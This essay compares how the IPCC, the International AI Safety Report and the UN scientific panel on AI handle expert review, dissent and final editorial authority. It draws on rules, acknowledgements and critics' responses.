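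Most of the reform was in guidance and practice, and some of it had begun before governments met. The Working Groups' support staff had drafted a joint guidance note on the role of review editors, which stressed the value of organising comments by topic and importance. In their reply, the IPCC's leaders said this note or a later version would be part of the training for the fifth assessment. They wanted both authors and editors to understand that editors had "the authority and the responsibility to insist" on high standards of quality and balance. Authors kept the main responsibility for sorting the comments.

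The same reply describes several practical changes. For the first time, all three Working Groups had selected review editors when they selected authors. Many chapters were to have three or more editors, up from the usual two in 2007. The Working Groups briefed editors on their tasks at the first author meeting the editors attended.

Working Group III tried something more useful with its special report on renewable energy. After the second order draft went out, its staff held a conference call with each chapter's review editors. They asked about the chapter's overall quality, its progress since the first draft, and whether the authors had handled reviewers' comments and non-journal sources well. The editors also received a file, compiled from information the authors supplied, that explained why each non-journal source was cited, who had commissioned it and what kind of review it had received.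 A file like that would have brought the WWF report, the source of the 2035 date, to the attention of the Asia chapter's review editors.

These calls served as an informal interim report. They gave the Working Group's leadership the editors' opinion while the authors could still change the chapter, whereas the written report that the rules require goes to governments at the end. An editor who thought an author was ignoring a serious comment could raise it at an author meeting, mention it on the call, and record it in the final report if nothing happened. The Co-Chairs could then press the author, but they also had a deadline to meet. Nothing in the guidance that the leaders described let an editor hold back the chapter until an answer came, so an editor could "insist" and the author could still refuse.

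Review editors' best leverage is probably their final report, since no chapter team wants governments to read that it ignored its reviewers. This works only if editors are willing to write that about colleagues they have worked with for several years.

### Did it help?

Very little research directly addresses whether the IPCC's post-2010 reforms helped. Palutikof and colleagues' count of where comments fall within chapters includes one volume from after the reforms, Working Group II's 2014 report, but it measures reviewers' attention, not how authors responded. Paul Edwards describes uneven effort among his chapter's review editors in the sixth assessment, but his account covers one chapter from one author's perspective. Neither work measures how many errors were prevented.

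The extra editors seem, at best, to have kept pace with the growth in comments. The sixth assessment received more than twice as many comments as the 2007 one. If the number of chapters stayed roughly the same, going from two editors per chapter to three left each editor with about 50% more comments than in 2007. Even with four, the load per editor would have risen slightly. Training may have made editors better at finding the comments that matter, which was the purpose of the guidance note, but I know of no count that shows whether it did.

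A fall in published errors wouldn't show that the changes to review had helped. In the same few years the IPCC also tightened its rules on unreviewed sources, rewrote its guidance on uncertainty and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, and any of these could have kept a bad claim out of a chapter. The list of known errors is also a poor measure. In comments recorded in the IPCC's 2026 paper, Germany complained that the IPCC doesn't publish errors consistently from one report to the next.

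That paper provides some of the better evidence on how the review editor role works now, because it records what members of the IPCC's Bureau think is wrong with it. Şiir Kılkış, a Bureau member, reported that the number of review editors was inconsistent and that the seventh assessment has more chapters than Working Group members can cover. The second point apparently refers to the norm that one of a chapter's review editors should sit on the Working Group's Bureau, which has only nine or ten members. She also wanted the IPCC to deal with cases where a review editor comes from the same country or institution as one of the chapter's lead authors. Such an editor may have to write a critical report about a colleague.

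Kılkış also suggested that review editors could find expert reviewers, especially for topics where confidence is low or experts disagree. Helping to identify reviewers has always been one of their four functions, and Switzerland made a similar request in 2010. If a Bureau member still has to propose it in 2026, many editors are probably not doing it. This is one person's list, and the paper gives no figures on how common these problems are.

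The reforms were sensible and easy to adopt, and they probably made some editors more active. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Editors still have too much work, and the people responsible for the report still appoint them. The IAC identified both weaknesses in 2010.

### The 2026 review of the Principles

The IPCC's Principles require governments to review them at least every five years. The Panel started a review in 2020 but postponed it during the pandemic because governments did not want to hold it online. Minutes of an Executive Committee meeting (IPCC, 2026) show that the Chair, Jim Skea, hoped to revive it at the Panel's March 2026 session in Bangkok, perhaps by setting up a task group led by two countries.

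The Bureau met in February and picked twelve topics to put before governments, including the selection criteria and responsibilities of review editors. That topic covered the problems of numbers and overlap, as well as the idea that review editors could organise group reviews on particular topics to cope with the volume of comments. Kılkış and Saudi Arabia also wanted the criteria for selecting authors to cover review editors explicitly, since editors represent the review and not the authorship. Malak Nory, another Bureau member, objected in writing that the number of editors was an operational matter and should not go to the Panel. No one supported a separate suggestion that the Bureaux should select expert reviewers.

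The Bureau's proposals did not include Sweden's 2010 idea. Review editors would still be unable to demand a better answer or delay a chapter, and the IPCC's own Bureaux would still appoint them.

The Bangkok debate hardly touched on review editors. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) records many governments' priorities, including copyright, conflicts of interest, the use of AI and the participation of developing countries, but it does not record any government singling out review editors. Many governments were content to work from the Bureau's list, which included review editors. Saudi Arabia wanted to clarify the role of government review. The IPCC (2026) grouped the further topics it received into seven clusters, one of which covered the review of drafts.

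Most of the argument was about procedure. Germany, Brazil and Russia were among those that favoured a task group. Sweden, Austria and China saw no need for major changes, and Canada, Italy and South Africa thought better guidance could achieve some of the improvements. India and Saudi Arabia opposed setting up the group at that stage, and neither wanted a deadline for the review. By the end of the week, governments could not agree to record that the existing procedures had worked well, because Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya objected to the phrase.

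The IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2026) records that the Panel agreed to consider the review "at future sessions, as appropriate". The decision created no task group, set no date and changed nothing about review editors. The next session, in Addis Ababa in October, was then suspended because of the dispute over the timetable. It resumed online in December with an agenda limited to the work plan and the budget, as *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) had reported.

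The Working Groups could improve their review practice without waiting for the Panel. In Bangkok, the IPCC's Legal Officer advised that changes in practice or guidance could address each of the twelve topics, though an amendment would suit conflicts of interest. During the present assessment, the Working Groups could ask their review editors to recruit missing reviewers or run group reviews. Stricter selection criteria would come too late for this assessment because the Bureaux have already chosen the editors.

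## Who comments on the International AI Safety Report, and who decides?

The International AI Safety Report has no review editors. Its Chair, Yoshua Bengio, picks the writers and the senior advisers, runs the meetings where governments' nominees comment on drafts, and makes the final decision on every sentence. Unlike expert reviewers at the IPCC, the nominees can have their disagreement noted in the report if they lose an argument.

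Britain, which commissioned the report, published the rules for it in February 2024. In a press release, the UK government wrote that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them. The rules share the IPCC's general aims, such as objectivity and an open process, but they do not provide for a review editor or require anyone to answer comments or keep a record of responses.

### The rules of February 2024

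The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) makes the Chair responsible for the whole report (paragraph 16) and gives him "final decision-making authority" over its scope, writers and content, including the wording of the final version (paragraph 17). He also appoints the senior advisers, who give the writers "direction, advice, and support". The report names both the writers and the advisers, and they share the credit for it.

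Governments choose most members of the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one person, and so do the UN, the EU and, since the first full report, the OECD. The panel should meet at least twice during the writing of each report to give feedback on drafts, with the Chair presiding.

The nominees don't have to be researchers. About half of the national nominees on the panel's July 2025 membership list, which the UK government published under the title *International AI Safety Report*, worked for a ministry or government agency. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and the Japanese nominee was Sony's chief technology officer. The terms printed above the list say that members also "share and promote" the findings in their own countries, an unusual duty for a reviewer. Someone who expects to present a report to ministers at home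 has a reason to get objections settled quietly before it comes out.

The secretariat gathers the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. It is hosted by Britain's AI Security Institute and includes some staff from Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works. In 2010, Germany wanted the IPCC's review editors and support staff to do a similar job of sorting comments. But the secretariat also has to deliver the report on time and advise the Chair in all his duties, so it is badly placed to tell him that he has treated a reviewer unfairly. The rules don't require it to report on how the review went.

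Suppose a panel member thinks the draft overstates how much today's AI models can help a novice build a biological weapon. The Chair and secretariat must first try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair may decide under paragraph 32. Under paragraph 33, the panel then sees a near-final version, and the secretariat must offer a dissent note, in a footnote or an appendix, to any member who still disagrees.

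The panel member can't get the sentence changed but can have the objection noted for readers. On a plain reading of the rules, the Chair can't refuse the note. The rules leave open who words it, how long it may be and whether the Chair may answer it, and they give the member no right to a written explanation. At the IPCC, authors answer the reviewer's comment in writing, but the reviewer can't insist on a note in the chapter.

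| Group | Who chooses them | Role under the 2024 rules | What they can insist on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | British government | Decides scope, writers and wording | The final decision |
| Writers | Chair | Draft the text | Credit by name |
| Senior advisers | Chair | Advise and support the writers | Credit by name |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments, UN, EU, OECD | Comments on drafts, at two or more meetings | Sight of a near-final version; a dissent note |
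| Secretariat | British government, as host | Collates panel comments, coordinates edits | Nothing on content |
| Outside reviewers | The rules don't mention them | None | Nothing |

A senior adviser who made the same objection about biological weapons would be in a weaker position, because paragraph 33 covers only the panel. This restriction is hard to justify by expertise. The advisers have included Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of such forecasts. Both are better placed than most government nominees to judge whether a chapter on AI capabilities is sound. The right to dissent belongs to representatives of governments and international organisations, which suggests that its purpose was at least partly diplomatic.

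An adviser who loses an argument can still publish the criticism elsewhere or, presumably, ask for their name to be removed from the report. A well-known adviser's threat to leave would have some influence on any Chair. Every edition has a disclaimer that the text does not represent, or does not necessarily represent, the views of any individual who worked on it.

Everyone involved can appeal to paragraph 8, under which reports should acknowledge "where and why" the wider expert community disagrees. This principle would cover most serious scientific objections, but only the Chair is responsible for deciding whether a draft meets it.

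### Do the 2024 rules still apply?

Strictly speaking, the rules on roles and disputes lapsed with the first full report in January 2025. Paragraph 15 limits everything after it to the "first two iterations of the first report", meaning the interim version of May 2024 and the full version. Under paragraph 14, the British government's principles and procedures should be reviewed and updated before any further report.

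There is no public sign that anyone did this. The change log on the document's web page, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), ends in July 2025, seven months before the second report. The only change it lists since publication is a new list of panel members. The page mentions the second report and describes the 2024 document as though it still applied, including the option of noting dissenting views.

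The Chair and secretariat most likely kept using the old rules without amending them, though they may have agreed new ones without publishing them. Either way, a panel member who wanted a dissent note in the 2026 report had no published rule that explicitly covered that report. This matters little while relations are good, but a member would most need such a rule in a dispute.

The description of the panel's job has also changed. The contributor pages of both late-2025 updates and the 2026 report say that the panel "provided technical feedback only", a phrase missing from the same pages in the two earlier editions. It comes just before a statement that neither the report nor the panel endorses any policy, so its main purpose may be to reassure governments that they haven't committed to anything. Taken literally, though, it would rule out objections to a report's tone or scope, which were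 the subject of the only known dissent notes from any edition.

### May 2024: two notes from Ireland

Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, credits 75 experts with the interim edition, most of them reviewers. Apart from the Chair, 17 people wrote the text, while 26 senior advisers and 32 panel members commented on it. The panel commented on the scope at the start and on a full draft later. The process took about six months from commissioning to publication.

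Few others had any input. Bengio excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's panel member came from Sony. The acknowledgements list five British organisations for their support and comments, including the AI Safety Institute, as the secretariat's host was then called. Three American academics and researchers also receive a special mention.

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" between the Chair's closing note and the glossary. It contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who was Ireland's nominee. In the first, he objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He thought readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report.

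In the second note, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to describe regulatory approaches alongside technical solutions. He also asked for them to cover human rights assessments carried out before AI systems are built and released, and called their absence a significant omission.

Neither note disputes a finding, and neither has a reply. Both are in abbreviated reported speech ("Noted concern that..."), so the secretariat may have written them from his comments. In the Chair's note, two pages earlier, Bengio wrote that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him. He listed subjects he wanted the next edition to cover in more detail, including the global AI divide and the environment, but did not list human rights assessments.

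It is hard to tell whether the notes had any effect. The January 2025 report warns in its key findings that uncertainty about AI can "evoke fatalism", a warning missing from the matching passage in the interim report. It may have been a response to Seoighe's complaint about tone, but nobody outside the process can know without a written reply.

His second note seems to have had less effect. Part of it asked for material on regulation, which comes close to the policy advice that the rules forbid. The 2026 edition moved away from the note's other topics. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, drops the earlier sections on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, and leaves broader concerns such as human rights to other assessments, including the UN panel's.

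### January 2025: the companies come in

Unlike an IPCC draft, the interim report was available for anyone to read for more than six months before the writers finished the full version. In his closing note, Bengio asked companies and civil society groups to send in evidence. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the writers received extensive feedback from scientists, companies, civil society organisations and policymakers. This public consultation was more open than anything the IPCC does, though nobody promised to answer the people who wrote in.

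The full report credits 96 experts: the Chair, 30 writers, 32 senior advisers and 33 panel members. Outside that total, 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies reviewed the text. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

Bengio said companies were included as reviewers because they had driven most of the recent advances in AI and produced research on risk that the report cited. That is a sensible argument, since a company may be the only reviewer able to spot a mistake about its own systems. But a company also has an interest in how the report describes those systems. The IPCC publishes review comments and the authors' replies, so anyone who suspects an oil company of softening a chapter can check. The International AI Safety Report names its corporate reviewers but doesn't publish their comments.

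The full report has no section of differing views. Seoighe was still on the panel, and may have been satisfied or seen little point in repeating himself. The rules also allowed dissent in a footnote, so the lack of a separate section doesn't prove that everyone agreed.

The experts write at the front of the report and in its conclusion that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The same sentence appeared in the interim report. The experts don't list the questions or say who took which side.

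The text is more informative about disputes in the field. For example, Bengio reports that some experts consider it implausible that humans will lose control of AI within several years, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. Readers learn the range of opinion, but not how many experts hold each view or where the report's own contributors stand. A reviewer who thought the passage gave one view too much space could only try to persuade the writers to change it.

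Writing of the report ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI released early test results for its model o3, which did much better than earlier models on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. The report came out in January with a signed note from the Chair, who wrote that the results could have "profound implications" for AI risks and that readers should keep them in mind when using the report's risk assessments. Footnotes in the key findings refer readers to his note.

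There is no indication that the panel or the outside reviewers saw the note before publication. Similar late additions caused the IPCC trouble twice, over Santer's chapter in 1995 and, by McKitrick's account, in the 2007 assessment. Bengio handled his better by putting the new material under his own name, keeping it out of the chapters and giving the date when writing had ended. Readers can see that it is his own judgement and discount it if they like.

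### The updates and the second report

By autumn 2025 the Chair had decided that a yearly report was too slow. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out in October and covered capabilities and risks. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management. Both credit the panel and 23 senior advisers. The acknowledgements name five outside experts who gave comments and support on the first update and three on the second. Neither update has a list of companies or civil society groups, and the opening pages contain no dissent.

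The full report of February 2026 had many more reviewers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a two-step review in which outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups commented on a consolidated draft. The writers considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate", wording that does not require them to make any particular change.

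| Edition | Panel nominees from | Senior advisers | Outside reviewers or commenters named | Disagreement recorded at front or back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | 30 countries, EU, UN | 26 | 5 organisations, 3 individuals | Two notes from Ireland's nominee; general statement |
| January 2025 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 32 | 19 civil society groups, 14 companies | General statement only |
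| October 2025 (update) | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 23 | 5 individuals | None |
| November 2025 (update) | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 23 | 3 individuals | None |
| February 2026 | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 24 | 30 civil society groups, 18 companies, about 70 individuals | No differing-views section |

That makes roughly 175 people and organisations for the 2026 report, not counting the writers. The IPCC's cities report drew far more, but reviewers for the AI report are chosen rather than allowed to register. It is unclear from the acknowledgements how the outside organisations were chosen. Several of the lesser-known ones come from countries with a seat on the panel, such as New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye, so perhaps the panel members suggested them. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page about that edition, lists four Australian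 groups and firms that contributed, along with the country's new panel member, Liming Zhu.

At least five of the civil society organizations that reviewed the 2026 report also had someone on its writing team: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, whose Malcolm Murray led a chapter. Colleagues may well have been blunt with one another, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. But Şiir Kılkış raised the same problem of overlapping affiliations about the IPCC's review editors.

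OpenAI was not among the company reviewers listed in January 2025 but joined them in 2026, while Zhipu dropped out. In the November update, Bengio and colleagues had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put extra safeguards on new models because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. All three companies reviewed the 2026 report, which discussed those decisions again.

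The accounts of the process at the front of the reports don't give the length of a review period, but the dates put an upper limit on it. Planning for the 2026 report ran from February to July 2025, and the report came out on 3 February 2026. Between the end of planning and publication, the team wrote the report and two updates. Two review rounds of the IPCC's normal eight weeks would have taken more than half of that time, so reviewers probably had a good deal less.

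First-hand accounts of what the review was like for those involved are scarce. In the reports, nearly all of them come from Bengio, who calls the panel's comments "invaluable" and thanks companies and civil society for making the text more comprehensive. Seoighe's two notes are the main exception.

### A government that left

The contributor page of *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". The departure of the United States is not apparent from this wording, but the abstract gives the exact number of nations as 29, one fewer than before (Bengio, 2026). The United States had a nominee on the July 2025 list, and both updates that autumn still counted 30 countries.

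Bengio said that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to put its name to the final one. It is unclear whether the United States disliked the content or was pulling out of international agreements, as it did with several around the same time. The Commerce Department, which had supplied the US panel member, did not respond to a request for comment.

A dissent note is meant for this kind of situation, because it would have let a government that objected to a chapter keep its seat and have its reasons printed. No procedure for handling comments would have helped if the reason was political. But if the objection was scientific, readers lost the chance to judge it, and they would most want to see objections from the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI developers.

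### Should the Chair have the last word?

Speed is the best argument for the Chair's authority. The 2026 report took a year from the start of planning. The IPCC's cities report will take about 17 months just to get from the first expert draft to publication, if it stays on schedule. Benchmarks that were hard when a chapter went out for review can be nearly solved by the time it is published. If 33 nominees had needed to agree on the o3 note, it would probably have come out too late to be useful.

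The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, made a related case in August 2024 for two separate reports, one under the UN and one on the risks of advanced AI, led mainly by independent scientists. The second would work much as the British-backed report does, but with wider international participation and a permanent home. Carnegie warned that running both through one organisation could make the risk report slower and less focused. It has since reviewed both full editions of the British-backed report, so it isn't a detached observer. Its argument also supports leadership by scientists, but not necessarily by a single scientist.

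The Chair's authority also protects the writers from governments. Around half the national nominees are officials, and the panel has included China and the United States. If the nominees had been given a vote, they could have traded changes to the text, as delegates do over an IPCC summary. Bengio writes that it was important to him that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence. A single editor can also keep thirty-odd writers consistent, and readers who find a mistake know who is responsible.

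Accounts of who decides are less clear than the rules. In the abstract, Bengio writes that "over 100" experts contributed and that "these independent experts collectively had full discretion". On the page about the process, Bengio and colleagues give that discretion to the writing team of about 30, under the Chair's leadership. The 2024 rules gave it to the Chair alone. A reader who saw only the abstract could easily think that all the contributing experts, including the government nominees, controlled the text.

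The main objection to giving the Chair the final decision is that he rules on complaints about his own report. Bengio has warned publicly for years that AI could pose an existential threat. That doesn't make him a biased editor, and he appointed advisers who disagree with him. But when Seoighe complained that the tone was too negative, the decision was Bengio's, so a sceptical reader has to trust that the complaint got a fair hearing.

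Others think reviewers will only stand behind a report if they have had some power over it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that the UN panel allow notes of dissent and have an advisory council that could revise the report's wording. Each amendment would need a two-thirds majority, as would the final report if consensus failed. The Initiative expects this to encourage "political buy-in".

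A similar procedure might have given governments a greater stake in the AI Safety Report. I doubt it would have kept the United States involved, because a country that objects alone would lose a two-thirds vote, just as it would lose an appeal to the Chair. The procedure would also let a large enough group of officials rewrite a scientific finding, which seems a lot to concede for their support.

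On balance, giving the Chair the final say seems right for a report that has to come out every year, but it doesn't justify leaving reviewers without answers. The IPCC's lead authors also control their chapters, and they must still reply to reviewers in writing. Speed is the only argument for the Chair's authority that also counts against requiring written replies for the AI report. Its strength depends on the number of comments, which the AI report has never published.

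The lack of a record would matter most after a serious mistake. The InterAcademy Council needed the IPCC's record of comments and replies to trace the glacier error. If the 2026 report contains a similar error, a reviewer may well have pointed it out, but nobody outside the writing team and the secretariat could learn this unless the reviewer had kept a copy and spoke up.

Nothing published suggests that the next edition will work differently. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release from the Chair's office that announced the second report, gives no date for a third and no plans for its review. The rules update that paragraph 14 called for would be the natural place to say who will see the next draft and for how long.

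## How does the UN scientific panel on AI settle disagreement?

The UN panel's 40 members negotiate a text until they reach what they call a broad consensus. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two co-chairs, has the final say over the International AI Safety Report, but nobody has that authority on the panel. In their first report, published in July 2026, the members don't explain how broad a consensus has to be or what a member who loses an argument can ask for.

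### What the General Assembly decided

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which covers the panel's working methods in only a few lines. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can set up working groups and "may also consult informally with external experts".

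The panel's members must give governments one summary report a year, and can also write thematic briefs when they think a subject needs one. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested groups. The co-chairs also report to the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views.

The Assembly's resolution does not provide for a vote among members, a dissent note, outside review or a duty to answer comments. The word "reviewing" appears once, after meeting and drafting, in a list of activities that candidates must promise to take part in. The people who write the report therefore also review it. Outside experts can contribute only through informal consultations, if the members decide to hold them.

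Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments settled for a vague resolution because they could not agree on fuller rules. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating its members, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

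The resolution doesn't settle who should write the panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC, member governments do that. Oweke concludes that the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs will have to write and administer the rules, which he calls a tall order for people who mostly meet online and don't know the UN well.

The panel's website adds little. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* answers the question of how outsiders can engage with the work by repeating the resolution's line about informal consultation and promising further information. If the panel has since adopted rules on review or dissent, it doesn't seem to have published them.

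### Three months and sixty meetings

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel in the autumn of 2025. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, and they first met on 3 March. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes three months of intensive work, with one three-day meeting in person and over 60 meetings online. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, said at the launch briefing that the writing took "about a month and a half", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

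Three staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel on content and language, and to the university only on administrative matters. This is a sensible safeguard, because the UN's technology office coordinates the rest of the secretariat and has policy aims of its own. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office. The note about the drafters' independence doesn't cover the rapporteurs, and the list doesn't include a description of their work.

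The panel's account of the process describes no external review. The report has pages for the panel's members, donors and secretariat, but no list of reviewers. The members call the report a baseline that prepares for "wider consultation with external experts". The word "wider" may mean that some members had already shown passages to colleagues, which the resolution would allow, but readers can't tell whether this happened.

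Governments could ask questions but had no power over the text, since the panel's findings do not need UN approval. Bengio told reporters that he and Ressa had met with the General Assembly on 19 June, twelve days before publication, and that member states had asked a lot about unequal access to AI.

The report shows signs of haste that an outside reader would probably have caught. Its 386 references include the same Cambridge study of AI toys three times and one article on flattering chatbots twice in a row, perhaps because the working groups compiled separate lists and nobody had time to merge them. Only one sentence, in the disclaimer, explains how far the 40 experts support the report, and it contains a small slip. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, when they presumably meant "unanimous".

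### How much do the members agree?

At the launch, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the text moved towards the centre and away from the most alarming claims. She said everything in the report had met that standard.

The disclaimer makes a weaker claim, describing a broad consensus in which "no member is expected to endorse every single point". That wording suggests that the 40 members did not agree on everything. Ressa was speaking by video link from Schiphol airport, and the written version is probably the safer guide. But a government official who heard her could easily conclude that each finding had unanimous support.

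Ressa meant her account of the negotiations as reassurance that the report doesn't exaggerate. But a minority view can be right, and negotiating towards the centre tends to remove it from the text or soften it until it's hard to recognise. Readers don't see which claims were dropped, or whether three members or nineteen wanted them.

The members do record uncertainty in the wider field. In a section on gaps in the evidence, they usefully explain that economic forecasts differ because forecasters make different assumptions about how fast people will adopt AI and how much new work it will create. Their entry on biological weapons is less helpful. They write that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous agents, and then that the real extent of the risk is poorly understood. A very worried person and a sceptic could both sign that, so readers can't tell whether the panel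 has members of each kind.

### The critics from Umeå

The best-developed criticism of the process is *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), published on 8 July, a week after the report. It accuses the panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". Tucker and colleagues, who work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, expect forty experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and think the panel is most valuable when it makes those disagreements visible. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she presumably wanted it to succeed.

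The panel's critics write that it has an explicit mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreements. That phrase comes from the panel's introduction to its report, while the resolution calls only for assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research. If anything, this helps the critics, because the panel chose the standard they accuse it of missing. They are less careful with the disclaimer, which they quote as "no member endorses every point". That would mean every member objected to something, but the panel wrote only that members weren't expected to endorse everything.

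Tucker and colleagues don't give an example of a disagreement that the panel left out. They infer from the size of the group and the wording of the disclaimer that the panel smoothed over disagreements. The inference is reasonable, and an outsider could hardly do better without a record of the discussions, but it doesn't show how much disagreement there was or whether any of it concerned an important finding.

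Their more specific complaint is that the report emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk, matching the research interests of some prominent members, and covers the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause less thoroughly. This seems a little unfair, since the executive summary's discussion of risks starts with sexual abuse material, severe mental health incidents and misinformation, and turns to catastrophic outcomes later. Still, the critics are right that the panel doesn't explain how it ranked its topics.

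They make five recommendations, three of which the panel could adopt on its own:

1. Publish a method for reaching conclusions, including the threshold for consensus and the treatment of minority positions.
2. Publish a record of how each report develops, with meeting summaries, records of deliberation, evidence submissions and responses to expert feedback.
3. Set out competing scientific views and the basis for each, in wording that shows how strong the evidence is.

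They want governments and the UN secretariat to act on the other two, which concern conflicts of interest and funding. The General Assembly requires members to disclose their interests, but the report contains no individual declarations. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on links between the panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

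The measures in the second recommendation have very different drawbacks. Members who know that their discussions will become public may argue less frankly, or settle disputes in private calls beforehand. Publishing replies to outside comments carries much less of that risk, but the panel would first have to ask for comments on a draft.

The critics argue that the panel warns against relying on AI companies' assessments of themselves, but then relies on evidence from developers or groups close to them. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months. That estimate appears to come from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems and whose work the panel cites. The panel could have replied in two sentences, explaining METR's relationship to the companies and why the panel trusted the measurement, so that readers could judge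 the answer.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026), another critic, found a tension within the report. He objects to its definition of AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, arguing that it departs from earlier official definitions by leaving out the people who build and train these systems. Yet on page 38 the panel says the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment. The IPCC asks its expert reviewers to look for such mismatches while authors can still fix them. Salvaggio's article came out two weeks after the report.

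### What the panel can say in its defence

The panel's best excuse is its timetable. The General Assembly had scheduled the first Global Dialogue for July 2026 but didn't appoint the panel's members until February. They had 17 weeks between their first meeting and publication. Two review rounds at the IPCC's normal eight weeks each would have taken 16 of those weeks, and even one round would have taken longer than the writing did.

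The panel can also point out that its report is labelled "preliminary". Its FAQ had announced an "inaugural annual report" for July. When the report appeared, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described it in a press release as groundwork for a first comprehensive report in 2027. Claiming less for the report was a reasonable response to a deadline the members hadn't set.

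UN officials were less restrained than the panel. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, told governments at the launch not to wait. In the press release, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the realities set out in the report as "independently verified". He may have meant only that the panel's members are independent, since nothing in the panel's account of its process supports the claim that someone else checked their work. A preliminary report can do without full review, but that makes it a weaker basis for telling governments to act at once.

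A reporter asked Bengio whether the panel should make recommendations, as many climate scientists now do. He replied that truth and preferences are different things, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He said people who had seen the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

This is a good reason to keep governments from approving the text line by line, but not a reason to forgo review by other scientists, who at the IPCC comment on a draft before governments see it. The panel could adopt that part of the IPCC's process without the rest. Even in 2026, twenty specialists could have spent a week commenting on the draft, though this would have shortened an already very short writing period.

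### The council that governments didn't create

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed giving governments a role in the process, including the council mentioned in the previous section, which could amend the report by a two-thirds vote. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out the full scheme in April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the resolution. The draft then in circulation provided for an advisory committee of 40 people and an expert committee of 20. The proposal would have replaced the 40 people with 40 member states.

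| | Oxford proposal, April 2025 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15–20 on a main committee, plus 15–20 in each of four working groups | 40, who form working groups as needed |
| Governments | A council of 40 elected states | The General Assembly, which hears from the co-chairs up to twice a year |
| Who can change the experts' text | Two-thirds of the council | Nobody outside the panel |
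| Who can add a note of dissent | Any state on the council; the industry or civil society council, if unanimous | No provision |
| Outside comment on drafts | From industry and civil society councils | Informal consultation, if the panel wants it |

The experts' text would stand unless 27 of the 40 states voted to change a passage. A single state that disagreed could add a footnote, much as a country can sign a treaty with reservations about one paragraph. Companies could add a footnote only if every member of their council agreed, and the council would include large developers, small firms and businesses that only use AI. Any footnote they added would therefore reflect a view shared across the industry, but a company with a sound objection that its competitors didn't share could not record it.

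The council was meant to win governments' support for the reports, but it would also have let them obstruct one. Since the final report needed the same two-thirds if consensus failed, 14 states could, on a plain reading, have withheld approval from the entire report. By Oweke's account, richer countries strongly opposed any government influence, so the council probably never had much chance. The Assembly ended up with a single body of 40 individuals and no other body to check their work.

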